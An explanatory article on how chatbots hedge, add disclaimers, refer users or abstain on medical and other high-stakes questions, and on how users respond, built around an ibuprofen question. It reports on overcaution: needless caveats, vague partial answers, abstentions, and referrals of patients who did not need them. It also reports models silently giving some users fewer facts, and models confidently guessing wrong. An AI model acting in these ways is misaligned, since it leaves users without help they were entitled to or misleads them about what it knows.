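# Hedged AI answers and who ends up making the decision

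## Hedges, disclaimers and the decision left to the user

Chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about medicines, debts, contracts and relationships, and many of their answers are qualified. A reply may describe its advice as uncertain, note that the chatbot is not a doctor, refer the user to one, or list several options without recommending any. Developers ask for much of this caution and have reasons for it. The worry is that it leaves the final judgment to users who may have asked because they could not make it themselves, and who may follow the chatbot's suggestion anyway.

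Whether the worry is justified depends on several separate claims about what chatbots write, what people do with it and who is responsible for the result. An ordinary question about a painkiller can illustrate them all.

### One question, six replies

Someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen belongs to a family of painkillers called non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), and shops sell it without a prescription.

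The right answer depends on which blood-pressure tablets the user takes. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, and *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's NHS, asks patients to tell their doctor if they take ibuprofen with it. Amlodipine is a different type of drug, and the NHS's *Amlodipine* does not list ibuprofen among its interactions, although the list is not complete. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand guide for patients, is stricter. It advises anyone on blood-pressure medicines to avoid anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen, and warns above all against combining one with both a diuretic ("water pill") and an ACE inhibitor or related drug, because the three together can damage the kidneys.

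Even that warning is less settled than it looks. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, studied 92,880 Japanese patients who had suffered acute kidney injury, and compared each patient's time on these drugs with their time off them. ACE inhibitors and related drugs alone left the rate of injury almost unchanged, at 1.03 times the rate off the drugs. NSAIDs alone multiplied it by 3.3 and diuretics alone by 9.9. The riskiest pair was a diuretic with an NSAID, and adding an ACE inhibitor to that pair made no significant difference. The median patient was 79 and the study left out as-needed prescriptions, so the figures do not apply directly to a younger person who takes two supermarket tablets for a sore back. They do suggest that the most important thing to find out is whether the user takes a diuretic. Users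 could easily be unaware that they do, because some tablets contain both an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, as Healthify points out.

Here are six replies that a chatbot might give. They are invented, and real answers often mix several of these forms.

| Form | Reply | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | "No. Take paracetamol instead." | Whether to believe it |
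| Hedged recommendation | "Probably not. Ibuprofen may be a problem with some blood-pressure tablets, so paracetamol might be safer." | How likely "probably" is, and whether "some" covers their own tablets |
| Recommendation with a disclaimer | "No. Take paracetamol instead. I am an AI and this is not medical advice." | Whether to believe it, and what the last sentence ought to change |
| Referral | "Ask your pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen." | How to reach one, and what to do about the pain until then |
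| Partial answer | "Ibuprofen is an NSAID. NSAIDs can affect the kidneys and interact with some blood-pressure medicines." | Which family their tablets belong to, whether the risk applies to them, and what to take instead |
| Abstention | "There are considerations on both sides. Only you can decide what is right for you." | Everything, including what the considerations are |

The right-hand column is a large part of the decision burden, meaning the work, worry and responsibility that fall on whoever makes the final choice. The plain recommendation keeps that burden lightest, but it doesn't warn the user that it could be wrong. The referral doesn't settle the matter, but it directs the user to a person who can read the label on the box. None of the six includes a question about which tablets the person takes, though the answer would settle most of the matter.

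### The terms

A hedge is wording that lowers an answer's stated certainty, such as "probably" and "might" in the table. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) starts from the 1973 work of the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that everyday concepts have vague edges and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Speakers can use them to vary how strongly they commit to a claim. Some researchers use the word more broadly. The rating scale in *Clash of Languages* (2026) also counts opposing arguments as hedging, and runs from a direct argument with no caveats to a response with so many that it takes no position. An answer at that upper end is an abstention, in which the AI withholds its judgment and tells the user to decide.

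Abstention is also loosely defined. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, counts expressions of uncertainty and cautious answers with a disclaimer as abstention. Readers therefore cannot compare percentages across studies without checking what each one counted. A single reply can also decline to judge and still give the user a judgment to follow, as in "I can't tell you, but I suppose it's fine." *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) recorded abstaining and answering separately. When the researchers steered five models towards abstaining, four mostly gave no answer. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of cases but also attempted an answer in 60% of cases.

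A disclaimer is a statement about the system or its limits that does not depend on the particular answer, while a referral is advice to take the question to a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 85% of the 35,055 answers to mental-health questions recommended a professional, but only 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. Twenty-one models included disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers and Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%, which suggests that disclaimers depend more on how a company built its model than on what the user asked. Referrals appeared in 95% of the answers to patients and caregivers, and even in 66% of the answers to clinicians.

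A partial answer gives general information without the specific, usable advice that the person asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which classifies how models refuse risky requests, describes a similar kind of reply called partial compliance, which seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. A partial answer need not be deliberate. The example in the table is accurate and could appear in a textbook.

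The remaining terms concern the user. Deference means adopting the AI's suggestion instead of making one's own judgment. It is often sensible, as when someone who knows nothing about kidneys takes paracetamol because a chatbot recommended it and comes to no harm. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts handing a decision to a system that should not make it. The paper treats over-reliance as a behaviour distinct from trust, since people may rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means ignoring good advice.

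Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and neglect contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both errors in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated hospital system, and told them that its alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Every case contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts, in 8% when the alerts were correct, and in 78% when the software failed to flag it. The faulty software also showed a false alert for a safe drug, and students withheld that drug in 64% of cases, against 7% without alerts. The false alert may have distracted students from the real danger, so the missing alert perhaps does not explain the whole rise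 to 78%. The person with the sore back could make the same kind of mistake if a reply warned about ACE inhibitors but not diuretics, and so gave the impression that a water tablet was safe.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A chatbot that attaches "I'm 70% sure" to a hundred answers is well calibrated if seventy are right. But if it attaches the same phrase to everything, the user cannot tell which thirty to check. A good hedge therefore has to be calibrated and has to vary with the answer. Models have a poor record here. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports that their expressions of doubt often do not match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models that are now long out of date reported about 94% confidence on average, regardless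 of the quality of their explanations.

### Four links

With these terms, the worry about hedged answers comes down to four claims:

1. The answer leaves the judgment to the user.
2. The user cannot exercise that judgment, or does not.
3. The user follows the content of the answer anyway.
4. Nobody who was able to prevent the resulting harm is answerable for it.

The account holds only if all four claims are true together. If each claim held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all four would hold in only about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). A critic can therefore seriously weaken the account without refuting every claim.

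Whether AI answers leave the judgment to users can mostly be settled by counting how often they do. In the October version of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that answers on medical, legal and financial matters should inform the user without giving the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. The answers should include a concise disclaimer, a referral or both, and users should not rely solely on them. The rules also reject empty replies. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and a chatbot breaks the rules by offering only a statement that it is not a licensed adviser and a remark about goals and risk tolerance. Counts showing that models usually commit to a recommendation, or hedge only where they are likely to be wrong, would refute the claim that answers leave the judgment to users.

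Experiments that track what users do after a hedged answer would test the claim that they cannot or do not judge for themselves. The claim would be wrong if these users read the leaflet, rang a pharmacist, or otherwise reached decisions as good as those of people who received a clear recommendation. The experiments would need to test ability and effort separately. The medical students had training and a reference book within reach, but most still missed the danger when the software did not display a warning about it.

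To find out whether people follow the content anyway, researchers have to give them the same advice with and without the hedge, and make the advice wrong some of the time. If the hedge leads people to drop wrong advice more often than right advice, it works, and people aren't simply following the content regardless. If they drop both equally, the hedge has only made them warier, reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, describes the goal as users who are confident enough to consider the suggestions and critical enough to question or verify them. Some evaluators require disclaimers without such evidence. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people looking for information, has a criterion named "Overreliance Prevention" under which personalised high-stakes guidance fails if it has no disclaimer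 or referral. The scorer checks only the text of the answer, not what readers did with it.

Such experiments face two difficulties. First, a pure abstention has no content to follow, so any harm from it must come by another route, such as a guess or a delay. Second, the usual measures of reliance were designed for systems that recommend one thing. The switch fraction, for example, measures how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what reliance would mean when a model argues for both options and recommends neither. They concede that the known cases of harm from inaccurate answers are often isolated, and they attribute this partly to the lack of suitable measures, but either way the size of the problem remains unknown.

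The claim about answerability covers two situations. In a responsibility gap, a harm occurs for which no one meets the usual conditions for responsibility. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The claim would not hold if courts or regulators held developers to account. It also would not hold if evidence showed that the user had a fair chance to avoid the harm, because the blame would then fall on someone who could have prevented it.

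### The case for hedging

The first defence of hedged answers is that the chatbot often does not know the answer. In the painkiller case it cannot know, because the user has not named the tablets, published guidance differs in strictness, and the Japanese data point to diuretics rather than ACE inhibitors. A flat yes or no would overstate what anyone could conclude from the question. Human advisers also hedge and refer people elsewhere. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* warns that the drug may not be suitable for people with a heart, liver or kidney condition, and sends anyone who is unsure to a pharmacist or doctor. It also advises readers to try paracetamol first in the meantime, if they can take it.

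Hedging can also limit the damage from errors. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one. By this ranking, a hedge makes a right answer slightly worse but a wrong answer less bad, so hedging is more justified when an error is more likely or would do more harm. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This is a demanding test, since "This may be a problem with some tablets" meets it only if the user can find out which tablets.

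Leaving a decision to the user can also respect their right to choose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its models should behave, asks Claude to respect users' decisions about matters within their own lives. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, OpenAI's model reply begins by telling them that only they can decide. A better-informed adviser probably couldn't improve on that, because the answer depends on what the user wants. The painkiller question is in small part like this, since people differ in how much risk they will accept to be rid of a sore back. But whether their tablets contain a diuretic is a question of fact, and leaving it to the user does nothing for their autonomy. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and counts reliance as acceptable where the person would endorse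 it on reflection.

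## How often AI models hedge, and why

Two studies report very different rates of hedging in medical answers from 2025, but they can both be right because they counted different things. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted disclaimers admitting that the AI is unqualified, and found them in 26.3% of language-model answers for 2022 but only 0.97% for 2025. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) also counted referrals, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models told the patient to consult a professional.

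### Disclaimers and referrals

Sharma and colleagues compiled 500 questions from popular health searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it mentioned the model's own limits, with a phrase such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count.

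The decline is measured from a weak starting point, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medicines and their interactions. The 2025 figure averages four models: GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave one in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did so in 2.1%. Rates varied by developer as well as by year. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 57.2% in 2024, when the average was 7.5%. Across all years, models gave the fewest disclaimers on questions about medicines (2.5%), so someone who asked about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets would rarely have seen one.

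The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images, and the simple average of the four 2025 models is roughly 10%.

Reis and colleagues selected 227 real messages to online doctors from patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them. In July 2025 they sent these messages to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o then rated every answer on a five-step scale that runs from no caution, through a general disclaimer, to three strengths of referral. Two doctors rated a sample of 240 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was moderate to substantial.

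The study labeled each answer only by its strongest caution. An answer that told the patient to make an appointment counted as a referral even if it also mentioned that an AI had written it, so the study did not measure how common disclaimers were. The questions also differed, and undiagnosed symptoms call for a doctor more often than general questions about a medicine do.

In 2026, *Curbside Chatbots* counted both referrals and disclaimers in the same answers, from 41 models, and referrals still far outnumbered disclaimers. The researchers sent their questions without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company can place ahead of the user's message), so the results describe the models' default behaviour.

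None of this shows that the models left the judgment to the user. Reis and colleagues did not assess the advice that came with the referrals, and a reply can both recommend paracetamol and mention the pharmacist. The models in *Curbside Chatbots* did recommend treatments, mostly ones that they rated well when they scored a full list of options for the same case. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often named options that they had rated below zero as a first choice, usually with conditions attached. The user then has to work out whether those conditions apply to them.

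Referrals are more informative if they vary with the case, and to some extent they did. All four models in the study by Reis and colleagues referred patients more forcefully when the symptoms were more urgent. Only 4 of the 160 answers to the most urgent messages lacked an explicit instruction to see a professional. But the models also referred many patients who didn't need it right away. The raters had judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the 227 messages, and the published counts imply that at least 57% of the answers to these messages explicitly told the patient to see a professional.

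How much a model hedges also depends on who appears to be asking. Many models in *Curbside Chatbots* gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, but gave simplified, hedged advice about the same case to lay users, who are less able to fill in the gaps.

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a related pattern in advice on quitting smoking. They tested six models in April and May 2026 with twelve invented users, aged 16 to 68. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of those to users aged 40 or 68, and the other five models also named them least often to teenagers. Some of this caution is defensible because US regulators have not approved the medicines for adolescents, although the official guidance rests on a lack of evidence rather than on evidence of harm. Five of the six models also gave self-described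 experts fewer facts than novices, which is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet included an average of 2.7 of the researchers' seven types of fact in its answers to experts and 4.2 in those to novices. The invented users also differed in smoking history, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. Users would find these omissions difficult to detect because nothing in the text marks them.

### What rewards hedging and what suppresses it

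After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The language model therefore learns the style that raters tended to prefer, whether or not that style made the answers more accurate.

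*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one with hedges. The paper is a philosophical argument built on earlier work and contains no new experiment. Its argument is consistent with a finding by Ulmer and colleagues, summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, that models favour decisive answers and use little hedging language.

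*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small study by a high-school student, suggests that raters' preferences can also encourage hedging, because raters may like balanced answers to divisive questions. The student put 100 questions to three small models and had one of them, GPT-4o-mini, score all the answers from 0 (no hedging) to 4. Answers to simple factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, averaged 0.07, and answers to questions of opinion averaged 1.59. The two accounts are compatible if raters reward confidence about facts and balance about opinions. However, neither source measured what raters did, and simple factual questions give models little reason to hedge whatever raters prefer.

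The same experiment showed that users can easily change how much a model hedges. The score for questions of opinion rose to 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats and fell to 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer with no qualifiers. This is partly just the model following instructions, but it means that the number of hedges in an answer is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is. When told to answer plainly whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that it is not, then added that the lack of qualifiers had been misleading.

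Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can also reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. A developer who picks the version with the best score on the first kind of test will tend to pick one that guesses.

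Tests of medical answers can give developers conflicting incentives to add disclaimers. *WildSEEK* fails personalised high-stakes guidance that lacks a disclaimer or referral. It also marks down health answers that contain specific targets for weight or calories, which could encourage partial answers. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual test of medical information, treats disclaimers as a defect. Its five-point scale runs from answers with no disclaimers to answers dominated by them, and a higher score means more intrusive "liability-hedging". A developer who added warnings to pass *WildSEEK* could therefore do worse on *MIRA*.

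The term "liability-hedging" implies that AI companies hedge to avoid liability, but the evidence for that motive is indirect. Reis and colleagues infer from the large number of disclaimers and referrals that developers know they could be liable. But companies also have a commercial reason to drop warnings. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–AI interaction at MIT, told O'Donnell that without disclaimers people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. This too is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives. A company can also move the warning into its terms of use, where a study that counts disclaimers in answers would miss it.

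The developers have published their rules on hedging. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to avoid "excessive hedging", and gives "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" as an example. Anthropic's constitution lists "adding needless caveats" as over-cautious behaviour. It also tells Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness, but allows it to decline openly. On medical questions, OpenAI accepts either a disclaimer or a referral, so a model that refers the user to a doctor without mentioning that it is an AI can satisfy all of these rules. Most answers in the recent studies fit that description. The rules are probably not the whole cause, because DeepSeek is bound by neither company's document and its model still referred patients in 93% of its answers.

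Companies that build products on these models can add their own rules. Yousefi and colleagues wrote a system prompt that required certain core facts in every relevant answer. It also forbade the models to leave out drug names because of the user's apparent age, or to send users to an authority figure instead of answering. The gap in how often answers to teenagers and adults mentioned prescription medicines shrank by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The total number of facts changed less predictably, rising in some models and falling in others. The researchers warn against aiming for equal treatment, because a good rule would take the user's age into account.

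### Models that guess

Too little hedging is still a problem. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. It calls this the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

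These rates don't account for how many questions each model can answer correctly. For example, a model that can answer 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers and decline to answer four questions. A model that can answer only 40 and guesses on 11% of the rest would give about seven wrong answers and decline to answer 53 questions. The weaker model's lower guess rate doesn't reduce the number of errors, and it leaves the user with much more work. Between models that can answer the same number of questions, the one that guesses less is clearly safer, and the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

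*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) found similar differences in advice about straightening teeth. The researchers compared 40 answers from each of four chatbots with expert consensus, and found safety concerns in 15% of ChatGPT's answers, 20% of Claude's, 42.5% of Copilot's and 62.5% of Gemini's. A common fault was failing to refer patients who needed an examination or further assessment, with 16 cases for Copilot and 15 for Gemini. At least one assessor saw overconfident wording in 19 of Gemini's 25 problem answers, but no assessor saw it in any of Copilot's 17. Tone and referral therefore have to be judged separately, since Copilot missed referrals without sounding overconfident. Google's models guessed least on AA-Omniscience but its chatbot did worst here, so a good result on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

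### How radiologists hedge

Radiologists have argued about hedging for much longer than AI developers have. They interpret scans for other doctors, who must then decide what to do, and their reports are legal documents as well as medical ones.

Computer searches of two large collections of radiology reports found similar rates of hedging. Hayes (2009), in *Research quantifies incidence of 'hedge' statements in radiology reports*, described a Stanford project that found uncertain or hedging statements in 30.9% of 900,600 reports. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, found words such as "likely", "could" and "suggestive" in 33.8% of 642,569 reports from one academic centre. The rate was 55% for chest scans and under 30% for general radiology, which may reflect how hard the images are to read. But rates for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%, and their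 specialties did not fully account for the spread. Among the 20 busiest radiologists, there was no significant link between years in practice and the use of uncertain language. Personal habit probably explains part of the variation.

Such searches cannot separate evasion from honest doubt. They count "Findings could represent pneumonia" as a hedge even if pneumonia is one of two real possibilities. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, reserves the word for "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment", and wants radiologists to state real doubt openly, as they would when talking to the doctor reading the report.

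*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists several motives for hedging, including real uncertainty, difficult cases, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news. The legal motive is easiest to see when the hedge tells the reader nothing. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) gives the example of a report describing a small clot in the lung as "not entirely excluded with absolute certainty". Every doctor knows that no scan can exclude anything with absolute certainty, but according to the essay, the sentence "throws the ball back in their court, legally". McCoubrie cites evidence that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability.

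He also describes a more innocent cause, which is that requests for scans often arrive with little medical history or no clear question. Radiologists can hedge less when they know what the referring doctor needs to find out. A chatbot that doesn't know which blood-pressure tablets someone takes is in a similar position, but it can ask and get the answer within seconds.

Radiology's best-known hedge is some version of "clinical correlation recommended", which asks the referring doctor to weigh the scan against the patient's symptoms and examination. The phrase is such a cliché that *Radiology reporting* (2018) quotes a spoof in which a "master radiologist" raises every known disease and then signs off with it. In the *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven US centres, radiologists thought the phrase more useful than emergency doctors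 did. The emergency doctors wanted a report to be definite or list the possible diagnoses, and to recommend a next step. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology report best practices* passes on sensible advice from the radiologist Curtis Langlotz to consider whether clinical correlation can resolve the question before using the phrase. By that test, "ask your pharmacist" is a good answer to the ibuprofen question because the pharmacist can identify the tablets, while "only you can decide" is a bad one because the user can't work out whether a tablet contains a diuretic just by thinking about it.

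Doctors mostly understand radiologists' milder hedges as intended. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (2021), radiologists and emergency doctors gave similar probabilities to 17 of 18 common phrases, and differed significantly only over "compatible with". But a phrase that both groups understand can still be inaccurate. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves radiologist reliability* describes research in which radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly".

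Even trained readers can struggle to act on a report that leaves the diagnosis open. For *Physician Perspectives on Diagnostic Uncertainty in Radiographic Imaging Reports for Pulmonary Embolism* (2025), Westafer, Walsh and colleagues interviewed 42 US doctors about scans that neither confirmed nor excluded a clot in the lung. Most had no organised approach to such results. They often prescribed blood thinners, which they saw as the cautious choice, and left further tests to whichever doctor saw the patient next. Most resisted the idea of reports that put a number on the uncertainty, and many worried that a number would leave them without a clear course of action.

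## How expressed uncertainty changes what users do

A hedge can help users find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong. If it hedges all 100, a hedged answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it hedges only 20, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5% for an unhedged one.

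| | Wrong | Right | Total | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| Not hedged | 2 | 78 | 80 | 2.5% |
| All answers | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same result and works for any hedge. The odds that an answer is wrong start at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The chatbot hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 13.3% of its right ones, so a hedge is six times as likely on a wrong answer. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio of 6 gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of error. A hedge is absent from 20% of wrong answers and 86.7% of right ones, a ratio of about 0.23, so the odds for an unhedged answer fall to 1 to 39, or a 2.5% chance of error. If the chatbot hedges everything, or hedges at random, the ratio is 1 and a hedge doesn't change the odds.

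A user with time to check 20 answers would find 8 errors by checking the hedged ones, but could expect to find only 2 by picking 20 at random. A hedged answer in this example is still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who can't check it and has no safer alternative should follow it anyway. In that case, the hedge changes only how they feel about following it. The person with the sore back probably has a safer alternative, since most people can take paracetamol, and a 40% chance of error is a good reason to take it instead.

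Users also have to understand roughly how much doubt a hedge is meant to convey. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that two people often have very different probabilities in mind for the same phrase. This is compatible with the finding that radiologists and emergency doctors mostly agree about such phrases, since two groups can have similar averages even when their members differ widely.

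### How much information models' wording carries

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether confident wording indicated accuracy in three models from 2024. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and were required to include an expression of confidence in each answer. In English, GPT-4o got 11% of its strongly worded answers wrong, compared with about 19% of its answers overall, so its strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. Llama-3.1-70B got 36% of its strongly worded answers wrong, compared with 33% overall, so its strong wording gave users no reason to trust an answer more. Because the prompts required expressions of confidence, these figures don't show how often the models hedge unprompted.

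When a language model picks an answer, it assigns that answer a probability, which researchers can read but ordinary users don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' confidence in the answers, and found that the probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than the models' wording was. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional tests, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

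The researchers then took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measured how often the right one had received higher confidence. Chance would be 50%. The models' internal confidence scored about 75% to 78%, but the participants scored only 59% to 60%. Participants also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

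Part of the problem was that longer explanations raised users' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in three lengths, each with three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than short ones, which in turn inspired more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Users were also much more confident when the stated certainty was higher, so when a long explanation begins with a hedge, the hedge lowers their confidence and the length raises it again.

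### What users do after a hedge

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on behaviour. In the study, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and in an impersonal form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

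| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Said they used their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. People without access to the AI reached the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time. Access to the AI raised that by 22.5 percentage points, and first-person hedges removed about a quarter of the increase.

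Hedging reduced over-reliance but left a good deal of it. When the AI was wrong, 67% of the people who saw no hedges gave its wrong answer. In the group shown first-person hedges, this fell to 48% for hedged answers, but only 35% of people without AI made the same mistakes. The group without AI also had the highest accuracy overall, though this is a poor guide to real systems, because the AI in the study was wrong half the time and few people would use a search engine that unreliable.

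The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one (a likelihood ratio of 1). A participant who knew this should have ignored the hedges. The experiment can therefore show whether people react to hedges, but it gives little evidence of how useful well-placed hedges would be. Participants' accuracy improved mainly because the AI was so unreliable that any reason to doubt it was likely to help.

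Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect, but comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group complicates this. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant drop, whereas first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. The first-person group was already warier of unhedged answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, 43.6% of them answered correctly, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

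One explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the system, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt the particular answer. The participants' own explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again than the other two groups that saw its answers. If so, impersonal wording may suit a generally reliable system that is unsure of one answer, and first-person wording may suit a system that people trust too much overall. No study has directly tested whether each wording works better in those cases.

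Hedges also prompted some people to check the AI's answer. In the first-person group, 34.1% said they based their answer partly on their own web search when the AI hedged, compared with 23.0% when it did not. Most participants who saw hedges took them as a sign that the AI couldn't answer the question properly. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding responsibility for a wrong answer, and someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to check.

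### Better-placed hedges

Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing informative hedges. They reanalyzed data from the 179 people in the second experiment, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. This suggests that people can use such hedges, although it was a simulation with existing data. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently hedged in the right places.

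Participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time across both experiments. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it, and the task gave them no other source to consult. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, similarly argues that in ordinary use people increasingly turn to models for information and so lack the background knowledge to judge whether an answer is plausible.

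### Strength and placement

A moderate hedge may work better than a strong one. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of the model's accuracy. This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. But the tasks differed, and "I'm not sure, but I would guess" may be closer to high uncertainty than to medium.

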